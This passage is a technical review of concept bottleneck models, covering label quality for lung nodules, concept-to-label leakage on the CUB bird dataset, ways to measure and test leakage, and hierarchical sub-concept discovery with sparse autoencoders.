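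They trained an ordinary network, without concepts, on LIDC-IDRI nodules with clearly low or high malignancy ratings. On the biopsy set, it recognised 88 of the 90 malignant nodules but misclassified 69 of the 90 benign ones as malignant, for an accuracy of 61%. Raising the rating at which a nodule counted as malignant reduced the false positives, but many remained.

Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a nodule already looks suspicious, so the benign nodules in this set were probably harder to classify than most. Even a network trained on the biopsy results reached only 62% accuracy. The choice of labels still made a difference. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the LIDC-IDRI nodules based on their similarity to nodules with biopsy results, which reversed more than half of the labels for nodules rated 4. A network trained on the new labels recognised 60 of the 90 benign nodules and 61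 of the malignant ones, raising accuracy to 67%. But it missed many more cancers than before, which could matter more to patients than the gain in accuracy.

### Concepts tested against other labels

In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) took the concepts and the malignancy labels from different sources. They used LIDC-IDRI ratings to train models to predict the eight concepts. They then used labels from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, to train a second stage that predicts malignancy from the predicted concepts and the nodule's size. For the first stage, they compared two existing networks that turn scans into numerical features.

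The concept predictions were poor. The better network explained 24% of the variation in subtlety ratings, 17% for spiculation and texture, and 15% for lobulation. For calcification, sphericity and internal structure, neither network did much better than predicting the average rating every time. On the nodules used for training, the better network appeared to explain 98% of the variation, which shows that testing on training data can be misleading.

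The model's ROC-AUC for malignancy was 0.86 on unseen nodules from the trial, and 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the network, on 2,487 nodules from a hospital in North Carolina. Size alone gave 0.86 and 0.73 on the same two sets, so the eight concepts added no measurable accuracy, though they did affect individual predictions. Raising lobulation from a low to a high value, with everything else unchanged, increased the predicted risk of cancer by an average of four or seven percentage points, depending on the network.

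A nodule's shape may still be useful for diagnosis, because the model received inaccurate estimates of the concepts instead of radiologists' own ratings. A better test would need ratings and outcomes for the same nodules. Researchers have begun to collect such ratings for scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* uses 1,261 nodules with radiologists' descriptions, and for *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), radiologists rated nodules without seeing the trial's clinical data. If the radiologists' ratings improved on size alone in predicting which of these nodules proved to be cancer, an explanation that used the concepts would reflect the disease as well as the raters' judgments.

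## Bird species from annotated attributes, and the problem of leakage

Radiologists rated each lung nodule separately, so two nodules with the same diagnosis could have different concepts. Researchers who work with bird photographs usually give every image of a species the same concepts. This removes many annotation errors, but it also lets a model predict the concepts correctly without detecting them in the image.

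### The dataset and its cleaning

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour, and the positions of 15 body parts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, far more than any other dataset.

Each image had a single annotator, an online worker who recorded which attributes they saw and how certain they were. Koh and colleagues cleaned these answers by majority vote. If most images of a species showed an attribute, they marked it as present in every image of that species. Otherwise, they marked it as absent in all of them. They then removed attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112.

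After this cleaning, the concept labels depend only on the species. If most photographs of a species show the brightly coloured male, a photograph of a brown female gets the male's colours too. A bird whose legs are behind a branch still gets a leg colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the cleaned labels with the workers' original answers and found that they agreed in about 82% of cases. Counting only the answers that workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84%. In almost two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker had seen an attribute that the cleaned label marked as absent.

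A model that described each photograph exactly as the worker did would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the cleaned labels. Standard models reach about 95%. They can do this by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes, whether or not those attributes are visible.

The cleaning also makes interventions look more useful than they may be. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model where correcting one concept also updates related ones. Five corrections raised its species accuracy on CUB from 72% to 97%. But the corrections came from the cleaned labels, so each one gave the model a reliable clue about the species, even when the photograph did not show the attribute. When Park made 20% of the corrections wrong at random, average accuracy over the full series of corrections fell from 99% to 82%. It recovered to 94% when the model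 accounted for the error rate. A person describing only what is visible would contradict the cleaned labels about as often, although not at random.

### How a concept score can reveal the species

Leakage is information about the decision that predicted concepts carry beyond what the true concepts carry. It is easiest to see with soft concepts, which pass a probability such as 0.75 to the final classifier, whereas hard concepts pass only 0 or 1.

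Suppose a dataset has three equally common species, and a network predicts the concept "red belly":

| Species | True value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 |

Every prediction is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. Both species have red bellies, so the true values cannot separate A from B, but the scores can. A final classifier could learn that 0.95 means A and 0.75 means B. If a user then looks at a photograph of species B, confirms that the belly is red and sets the score to 1, this correct intervention changes the classifier's answer from B to A, which is wrong.

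Joint training encourages such scores, because the concept predictor also learns from errors in predicting the species. But leakage can also arise without joint training. For example, species B might have a paler belly, which makes the network less certain.

### Measuring leakage

Alshami and colleagues measure concept-to-label leakage with a score that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. For concept i it is

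CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is its true value and y is the class. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H(y) is the entropy of the class, or how uncertain we are about it before we know anything else. The first fraction is the share of this uncertainty that the prediction removes, and the second is the share that the true value removes. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, and averaging over the concepts gives a score for the model.

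In the example, H(y) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The predicted score identifies the species completely, so the first fraction is 1. The true value removes 0.92 bits, so the second fraction is 0.58 and the leakage is 0.42.

Predicted concepts can also carry information about one another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes this inter-concept leakage, which occurs when

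I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

The right-hand side is the information that the true value of concept i gives about concept j, and the left-hand side is the information that the prediction for i gives about j. Some overlap between concepts is normal, since birds with black wings often have black tails, so only the excess of the left side over the right is leakage. If species A is the only one with a long tail, the true value of "red belly" gives 0.25 bits of information about "long tail", but the predicted score for "red belly" gives 0.92 bits.

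Researchers can only estimate these quantities, because real scores vary continuously. The concept-to-label score also has a weakness on CUB, because it treats the cleaned labels as the truth. A model that recognised the species and looked up its attributes in a list would have no leakage by this measure, even though it would be wrong to tell a user that the model had detected those attributes.

### Tests with meaningless concepts

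Another way to check whether a model depends on its concepts is to replace them with nonsense. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language models, which place images and texts in one numerical space and can therefore score an image's similarity to any phrase without annotated examples. The paper used sensible concepts from a language model, words from a Wikipedia page about Roman law, and random strings of letters.

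Many recent concept models compute concepts from image features z with a linear step, W_c, and the class from those concepts with another, W_f, giving W_f W_c z. The two steps are equivalent to a single linear step, so if there are enough concepts, the model can compute anything that a linear classifier without concepts could. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, such models reached more than 85% accuracy with either random strings or Roman law terms as concepts. Models using legal terms such as "jurisprudentes" were as accurate as those using visible features.

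Tapli and colleagues then added a non-linear step before the concepts. This model scored about 85% with sensible concepts and about 25 percentage points less with random strings, so the choice of concepts now made a difference. But that still leaves roughly 60% accuracy with random strings, where guessing would give 1%, so the non-linear step reduced leakage without removing it.

They also propose checking a set of concepts before training by measuring how strongly each image's scores are concentrated on a few of them. The measure is an entropy over the 100 highest-scoring concepts, with a maximum of about 4.61, and lower is better. On ImageNet100, sensible concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. On CUB the gap was much smaller, at 4.31 for the bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms. The vision-language model may not have distinguished fine details of birds well, in which case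 its scores would be a poor substitute for human labels.

For models trained on human labels, a similar test is to shuffle the labels. If every image receives the concept labels of another random image, the labels carry no information about the species, so a model that stays accurate must be getting its information some other way. On CUB, researchers would have to shuffle by image, not by species. If each species received another species' list of attributes, the labels would still depend only on the species. A network could learn to label crows as having red bellies and white wings, and predict both the shuffled concept labels and the species accurately even though most of its concepts were wrong.

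### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues first tested how well the species can be identified from the concepts alone. They trained several classifiers on the workers' original answers for the 112 concepts, without the images. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while common concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict limit, because the answers contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit visible differences of degree. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

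Some of these models' accuracy comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers and also reports a single score for it. A CEM trained on the cleaned labels identified 76.9% of the birds correctly, but a new classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With the workers' original answers as labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. The lists of numbers contained the information missing from the scores. The gaps for an ordinary concept bottleneck model were smaller, at 3.6 points with the cleaned labels and 1.0 with the original answers.

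The scores can also carry information about the species that does not come from the named attribute. To study this, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score could use. The table shows results with the cleaned labels. Species accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the concept scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
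|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Species accuracy falls substantially when the model must score attributes such as wing colour from a small patch instead of the whole bird. Leakage doesn't explain all of this loss, because a small patch may not contain a whole wing pattern, and the networks also differed in other ways. Training the 33-pixel model to predict concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%, so the scores became more useful for identifying the species even though they described the bird less accurately.

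Even with small patches, a score did not always come from the right part. With the cleaned labels, the strongest evidence lay near the correct spot for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head, which is distinctive, to predict the colour of the body. With the original answers as labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though tails and legs remained below 10%.

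Blurring the body part that a concept describes should lower the concept's score. In the 33-pixel model, the score fell by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CEM, it fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a reader could not have told why from the concept scores.

A bird's species may be easier to recognise than its attributes. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that simple classifiers learned CUB's concepts much less well than its species. Similarly, toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to learn than the room label "bathroom". A classifier whose explanation cites a bathtub as the reason for predicting "bathroom" may actually have inferred the bathtub from the room.

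### Hard and soft concepts compared

CBM-Bench, a benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, compares three hard and three soft models on CUB and on two datasets whose concepts are object parts. The table shows how accurately the models predict the class.

| Dataset | Hard models (%) | Soft models (%) | Network without concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
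| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |

The clearest evidence of leakage in the benchmark comes from PartImageNet. It has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. A classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% class accuracy. The soft models predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy and the classes with over 70%, so their class accuracy must depend mostly on information other than the concepts.

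Hard models had almost no concept-to-label leakage on any dataset. This reduced their accuracy only slightly on CUB, because the cleaned labels differ between species and a correct list of attributes is enough to identify the bird.

A test with artificial images suggests that the models had learned each of these lists as a whole. Each image shows a bird with one attribute replaced by another, so the combination no longer matches a known species. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. Hard models had almost no measured leakage but did no better than soft ones.

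Results on whether models use the right region of an image depend more on the method used to trace the evidence. With one common method, 26% to 40% of the evidence for CUB concepts fell inside the correct region. With another, 53% to 68% did.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from bad labels. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generated datasets with a known rule connecting concepts to classes. In one, a model classifies cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents according to features such as the shape of the head and feet.

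When the model had the right concepts, it classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after all its concepts were corrected. A network without concepts reached 88%. The researchers then replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific shapes that appeared in the training data. The test data also contained four new shapes, which none of the six concepts could describe. Accuracy was only 85.7% even after every concept was corrected, because interventions cannot add a concept that the model lacks.

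They also had CLIP, a vision-language model, label the concepts. One concept bottleneck model trained on these labels was 71.9% accurate. Correcting all its concept predictions lowered accuracy to 53.6%, close to guessing. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own predictions to 0 or 1 and fed them back in. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on the exact scores, like the classifier in the red-belly example. This test needs no true labels, so anyone with access to a trained model can run it.

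The benefit of corrections also depends on their source. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections gave the concept bottleneck model 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, which was also the concept the bottleneck model most often got wrong.

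In the second dataset, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model could pass uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided itself. A concept bottleneck model decided about 80% of them, while a network without concepts decided about 3%. Dividing the task into steps helps a lot here because the concepts are complete and the rule is simple. But small errors add up across the 27 concepts. When the images were less sharp, each concept was only slightly harder to detect, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

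### Whether leakage can be useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If no concept mentions scales, a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, however well it is trained. A model can then either misclassify them or use information that the concepts leave out. People give partial explanations too, and a partial explanation of a correct answer is more useful than a full explanation of a wrong one.

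On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concepts miss about the class, and each concept's own information must stay in a known place, where a user can change it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

The expression g(x | C := c) is the model's internal values after someone has set every concept to its true value c. The term therefore penalises answers that are still wrong after all the concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

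The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's concepts. A strict model, whose final classifier learned from the true concepts, identified 47.6% of the birds. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%. The leaky model predicted the concepts almost as well, with a ROC-AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) of 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for the strict model. It also remained more accurate than the strict model at identifying birds as users corrected concepts.

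The leaky model weighted the named concepts much as the strict model did. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the additional loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky model was as interpretable as the strict one and far more accurate.

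Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign when concepts are missing, and they do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They argue that researchers should find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The usual measures cannot identify that source on CUB. With species-level labels, a score for "curved beak" can be accurate and respond well to recorded corrections even if it follows the species and not the beak. A person who then corrects the score by looking at the beak is judging a different feature from the one the model used.

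The weights show that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one, but not how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. The leaky model's accuracy is 26 points higher, so for at least a quarter of the birds, it is right and the strict model, which uses only the named concepts, is wrong. A user who sees only those concepts cannot tell which birds these are. Espinosa Zarlenga could answer that the strict model is hardly better, since it gets these birds wrong. That is a good reason to use the leaky model to identify birds, but a weaker reason to trust its list of concepts as an explanation, unless the model also shows how much of each decision came from the unnamed units.

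Relying on leaked information can also fail when conditions change, a risk that Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges. In the robot experiment, a CEM's internal values contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the model had not learned to use. A classifier trained on robots with those feet could read the shape with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time.

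### Two levels of hard concepts

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models with Supervised, Hierarchical Concept Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent leakage instead. Hard concept values are either 0 or 1, so a network can't use 0.95 and 0.75 to stand for different species. But it could still encode a class as an arbitrary combination of concepts.

Sun and colleagues therefore also use the class labels to supervise the concepts. Each class has a set of relevant concepts, and the network learns to activate those of the correct class. A predefined table connects concepts to classes, so no final classifier can learn a different mapping. Two classes can receive different scores only if their concepts differ. The hierarchy helps here because two birds may share a general concept such as "tail" but differ in a more specific one beneath it, such as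 "long tail" or "forked tail".

The design prevents leakage through the final classifier. It does less to prevent leakage through the concept predictor, because a network that learns a set of concepts for each class can recognise the class first and then activate the set. CUB's cleaned labels also make this possible. The design also needs concepts detailed enough to separate the classes, or it will lose accuracy as the hard models did on PartImageNet. The trees of concepts discussed later address a related problem by limiting which concepts each choice can use, while methods that find sub-concepts try to supply the missing detail.

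### How many concepts people can use

Adding concepts can make a list more complete, but a long list is harder to use. In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online participants, using explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants had to find the concepts in an image and predict the model's output. They recognised 72% of the concepts when there were 8, but only 57% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32, though explanations at the time often used hundreds.

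Even short explanations helped little with predicting the model's answer. Participants who saw 8 concepts were right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw example images instead. Results varied widely between people, so this difference is weak evidence that concepts help.

CUB has 112 concepts, far above the limit that most participants preferred. An explanation could instead give a short rule or list only the most important concepts, which would be easier to read. But either would leave out some of what the model used, even if the model has no leakage.

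## Finding sub-concepts from coarse labels

A short list of general concepts is easy to read and cheap to annotate, but it may lack the detail that separates one class from another. For example, "contains vegetables" is true of both risotto and chips. Hill and colleagues try to recover the missing detail from a network trained only on coarse labels. They search its internal values for finer concepts, such as "contains onions", and then train a second network, called a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), that uses both levels of concept.

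### Two vectors for each concept

The search starts from a concept embedding model (CEM), the design with a list of numbers, or vector, for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image: c⁺, for the concept being present, and c⁻, for its being absent. A scoring function reads both and returns the probability p that the concept is present. The final classifier receives the mixture

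c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

Suppose c⁺ is (2, 0), c⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, 0.9). If a person sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, the classifier receives (2, 0) instead. To make the classifier respond well to such corrections, training replaces each predicted probability with the true value about a quarter of the time.

Both vectors depend on the image, so two photographs of birds with white wings can have different values of c⁺. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings" and found two large groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Each group contained smaller clusters of birds of the same species, which they took as a sign that the model was learning a hierarchy. They also trained a CEM on only 28 of CUB's 112 concepts. A simple classifier could then predict the other 84 from the CEM's vectors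 with 94% accuracy.

This extra information can also be described as leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out that training compares only the probability p with the concept label, so the vectors can carry any other information that helps with the decision. In their tests, CEMs whose vectors held more information about the class were more accurate. They cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts left a CEM's accuracy almost unchanged.

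Hill and colleagues are therefore trying to name information that has leaked into the vectors. They may find real sub-concepts, such as onions, or only the classes themselves, such as risotto.

### Splitting a concept

Hill and colleagues call their search Concept Splitting. They run a trained CEM on all the training images and store each concept's mixed vector and probability. For "contains vegetables", they put the vectors with a probability above 0.5 in one set and the rest in another. Sub-concepts found in the first set are positive, meaning they can be present only when vegetables are, and those found in the second are negative, meaning they can be present only when vegetables are absent. For the concept "the digit is greater than 3", "4" is a positive sub-concept and "2" is a negative one.

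They then train a sparse autoencoder on each set. This is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's own direction and adds the results. For an input vector e,

f = σ(W_enc e + b_enc) and ê = W_dec f + b_dec,

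where f holds the activations, σ is the step that sets most of them to zero, and ê is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the squared distance between e and ê. The hope is that a few features can rebuild the input well only if each stands for something that recurs in the data.

Hill and colleagues use the version from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024). For a batch of n vectors, it keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch, so some vectors can use more than k features and others fewer. After training, it instead keeps activations above a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

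The threshold also turns features into labels. An image is labelled as having the new sub-concept if the feature's activation is above the threshold. All other images are labelled as lacking it, including every image in which the CEM did not detect the parent concept. For one feature found in a dataset of handwritten digits, a sample of labelled images was enough to show that it meant "the top digit is 6".

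The autoencoder's settings suit this task less well. Hill and colleagues kept the default dictionary of 12,288 features, with 32 active on average. Bussmann and colleagues developed their method for language models, whose vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the vectors in these CEMs contain only 16. In principle, 16 features are enough to rebuild any such vector exactly, so a limit of 32 does little to make the autoencoder learn compact descriptions of the vectors.

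Such a large dictionary can also contain useful features by chance. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning they are the same. Among 12,288 random directions in a 16-dimensional space, there is about an even chance that at least one has a similarity above 0.8 to a direction we choose in advance.

Hill and colleagues also tried clustering, which puts each vector into exactly one group. They chose the number of groups by how well separated the groups were. Clustering suits sub-concepts that exclude one another, such as digits, but not ones that can appear together, such as onions and carrots in a kitchen. It also takes more computation, because they had to repeat the clustering for each possible number of groups.

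### From sub-concepts to the parent

A HiCEM learns from both the coarse labels and the discovered ones. Like a CEM, it first computes a positive and a negative vector for each coarse concept. A sub-concepts module then uses the positive vector to compute a vector and a probability for each positive sub-concept. It multiplies each sub-concept's vector by its probability, and the sum of these products becomes the coarse concept's final positive vector. A second module does the same for the negative sub-concepts.

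The parent's probability is

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and p⁻ the highest among the negative ones. Suppose the model gives onions a probability of 0.9 and carrots 0.2, and the strongest negative sub-concept has 0.3. The probability of "contains vegetables" is then ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8.

An exact maximum would send a training signal only to the highest-scoring sub-concept, so the model uses a soft maximum, an average in which each probability p has a weight proportional to exp(200p). In the example, the weight for onions is e¹⁴⁰ times the weight for carrots, so the result is almost exactly 0.9.

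The formula limits how far a parent and its sub-concepts can contradict each other. In an earlier example, a model gave apple a probability of 0.9 and fruit only 0.2. With this formula, the parent's probability is always at least half of p⁺, so fruit would have at least 0.45. Smaller contradictions are still possible. In the kitchen example, the model gives onions a higher probability than vegetables, although any picture with onions contains vegetables.

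Hill and colleagues justify using p⁺ by saying that a parent can be present only if one of its positive sub-concepts is. This is true of a digit from 0 to 6 that is greater than 3, because it must be 4, 5 or 6, but it is not true of fruit if Concept Splitting has failed to find pineapples. If a pineapple is the only fruit in a picture, correctly low probabilities for apples, pears, oranges and bananas would wrongly reduce the probability of fruit.

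### Correcting a sub-concept

A person can correct either level of a HiCEM. If the picture in the example has no onions, the person can set the onion probability to 0. Carrots, at 0.2, then become the strongest positive sub-concept, and the parent's probability falls to ½(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.45.

Confirming a sub-concept has a larger effect. If the person says that carrots are present, the model sets carrots and their parent, vegetables, to 1 and every other positive sub-concept of vegetables to 0. The final classifier then receives the vector for carrots instead of the parent's mixture. This works for digits, since a digit cannot be both 4 and 5, but in a kitchen with both carrots and onions, correctly confirming carrots also sets onions to 0.

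### Deeper trees

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (March 2026) extended the method in *Digging Deeper*, so that "fruit" can lead to "apple" and "apple" to "red apple". They replaced the sparse autoencoder with a hierarchical one, which has 4,096 upper features, each with its own dictionary of 512 lower features. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest upper features and the 16 strongest lower features under each, then adds the contributions of both levels to rebuild the vector. A lower feature can contribute only when its parent is active, a restriction called gating.

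The idea comes from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, in which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) studied a language model. A vector that represents a corgi must also represent a dog, so they built "corgi" by adding a more specific part to "dog". One upper feature they found concerned marriage, and its lower features included engagement and divorce.

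Gating ensures that every image with a lower feature also has the upper one, so this pattern is not evidence that the autoencoder has found a real hierarchy. A lower feature of "apple" might mean "red apple", but it might also mean "apple in a dark kitchen".

Muchane and colleagues also penalise their autoencoder when the upper features alone rebuild the input badly. This encourages upper features that are meaningful on their own, beyond switching lower ones on. The autoencoder in *Digging Deeper* uses only the standard reconstruction error. It also has about two million lower features for vectors of 16 numbers, so chance matches are an even greater concern.

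The new classifier, Deep-HiCEM, nests one sub-concepts module inside another. For example, it computes positive and negative vectors for "apple" from the preliminary vector for "fruit", and "apple" can have its own module for its varieties. Another layer compresses the vectors of all the sub-concepts into a single vector for their parent.

Deep-HiCEM also computes the parent's probability by scoring the parent's two preliminary vectors directly, as a CEM does, and no longer uses the sub-concepts' probabilities. An undiscovered type of fruit therefore no longer lowers the probability of "fruit". But the new formula allows a probability of 0.9 for apples and 0.2 for fruit. When a person corrects the model, confirming a positive sub-concept still confirms its parent.

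### Accuracy on five kinds of image

Hill and colleagues tested both models by giving them coarse concepts and holding back finer ones:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Coarse concepts provided | Finer concepts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST-ADD) | The sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 6 | Whether each digit is greater than 3 | The exact digits |
| Shapes | 48 combinations of shape, colour and background colour | Polygon; light or dark colours | The exact shape and colours |
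| Birds (CUB) | 200 species | Light or dark colour of each body part | The exact colours |
| Animals (AwA2) | 50 kinds of animal | Patterned coat, teeth, limb ends, natural weapons and other attributes | Stripes, buckteeth, paws, horns and so on |
| Kitchens (PseudoKitchens) | 10 recipes | Fruit, vegetables, pasta and some single ingredients | Each kind of fruit, vegetable and pasta |

PseudoKitchens is a dataset of 12,000 realistic pictures of five kitchens, rendered with 3D graphics software. It records exactly which pixels show each ingredient. A second version, PseudoKitchens-2, has 12 recipes, some of which require particular varieties of apple, potato or pepper.

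The table below gives the share of images each model classified correctly, averaged over three training runs. The "black box" is a network of the same design trained without concept labels.

| Dataset | Black box | Bottleneck model | CEM | HiCEM | Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shapes | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Birds | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
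| Animals | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Kitchens | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| Kitchens-2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The hierarchical models lose little accuracy compared with a CEM. They do worst on birds, where they are six or seven points below the black box. Hill and colleagues also trained an ordinary CEM on the same coarse and discovered concepts in one flat list, and it reached an accuracy of 0.79 on birds. A model can therefore use the discovered concepts and keep nearly full accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from the hierarchical design.

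In the digit task, much of the information bypasses the coarse concepts. Suppose all digits are equally common and we know only whether each one is greater than 3. The best strategy, guessing the most likely sum in each case, would be right 27% of the time. The CEM reached 92%, so its vectors must contain much more information about the digits than the two concepts in its explanation, and Concept Splitting can find sub-concepts in that extra information.

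A HiCEM trained without sub-concept labels was 93% accurate on the digits, slightly more accurate than the one trained with them. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named sub-concepts explain the decision.

### Matching discoveries to a concept bank

A discovered feature has no name, so there is no obvious true value to compare it with. Hill and colleagues put the held-back finer concepts in a "concept bank", each with a parent assigned in advance. They compare each bank concept with the features discovered under its parent and match it to the one with the highest ROC-AUC, provided the score is above 0.7. They leave unmatched features out of both the average score and the HiCEM's training.

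They then measure how well the trained model predicts the matched concepts in new images:

| Dataset | HiCEM without sub-concept labels | HiCEM | Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Birds | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Kitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | – |
| Kitchens-2 | – | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On Kitchens-2, Deep-HiCEM averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. Most of the varieties in the bank had a match in every run, so the method can find some structure at the third level.

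These averages cover only the concepts with a match, so a method that found two of ten bank concepts and predicted both very well would have a high average despite missing the other eight. The share of bank concepts with a match would be as informative as the average.

The 0.7 threshold is also lenient. When both the label and the truth are yes-or-no values, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of positive cases labelled "yes" and the share of negative cases labelled "no". A feature that detects onions in half of the pictures that contain them and wrongly reports them in 5% of the others scores 0.725, so it counts as a match.

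Part of the score can also come from merely repeating the parent concept. Concept Splitting labels every training image, including those where the parent is absent. If the comparison covers all of them, a feature that only repeats "the digit is greater than 3" scores ½(1 + 4/6) = 0.83 as a detector of the digit 4, because it finds every 4 and correctly rejects 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are four of the six other digits. Repeating "the digit is not greater than 3" scores 0.75 for each digit from 0 to 3. All seven digits could therefore pass the threshold, with an average of 0.79, even if the method had found no sub-concepts. Comparing only images in which the parent is present would remove this advantage, because repeating the parent would then score 0.5.

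The HiCEM's 0.93 on digits is well above 0.79, so the method found something. The HiCEM without sub-concept labels is a useful comparison on every dataset, because its sub-concepts are also tied to the parent. Concept Splitting improved on it by 0.04 to 0.15, with the largest gains on animals and kitchens. The comparison slightly favours Concept Splitting, which can choose the best match from thousands of features, while the unlabelled model has far fewer candidates.

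The clustering results partly address this objection. Hill and colleagues named each group after its best match in the bank, with no minimum score, and merged groups with the same name. The average score was still 0.94 for digits and shapes, 0.90 for birds and 0.86 for kitchens. Clustering offers far fewer candidates than a dictionary of 12,288 features, so the dictionary's size cannot be the only reason for the high scores.

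*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that sparse autoencoders can explain much of the variation in data while recovering few of its underlying features. It tested a BatchTopK autoencoder, the type used in Concept Splitting, on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, the autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variation but closely recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, it recovered under a tenth of them all, and nearly all of those recovered were common ones.

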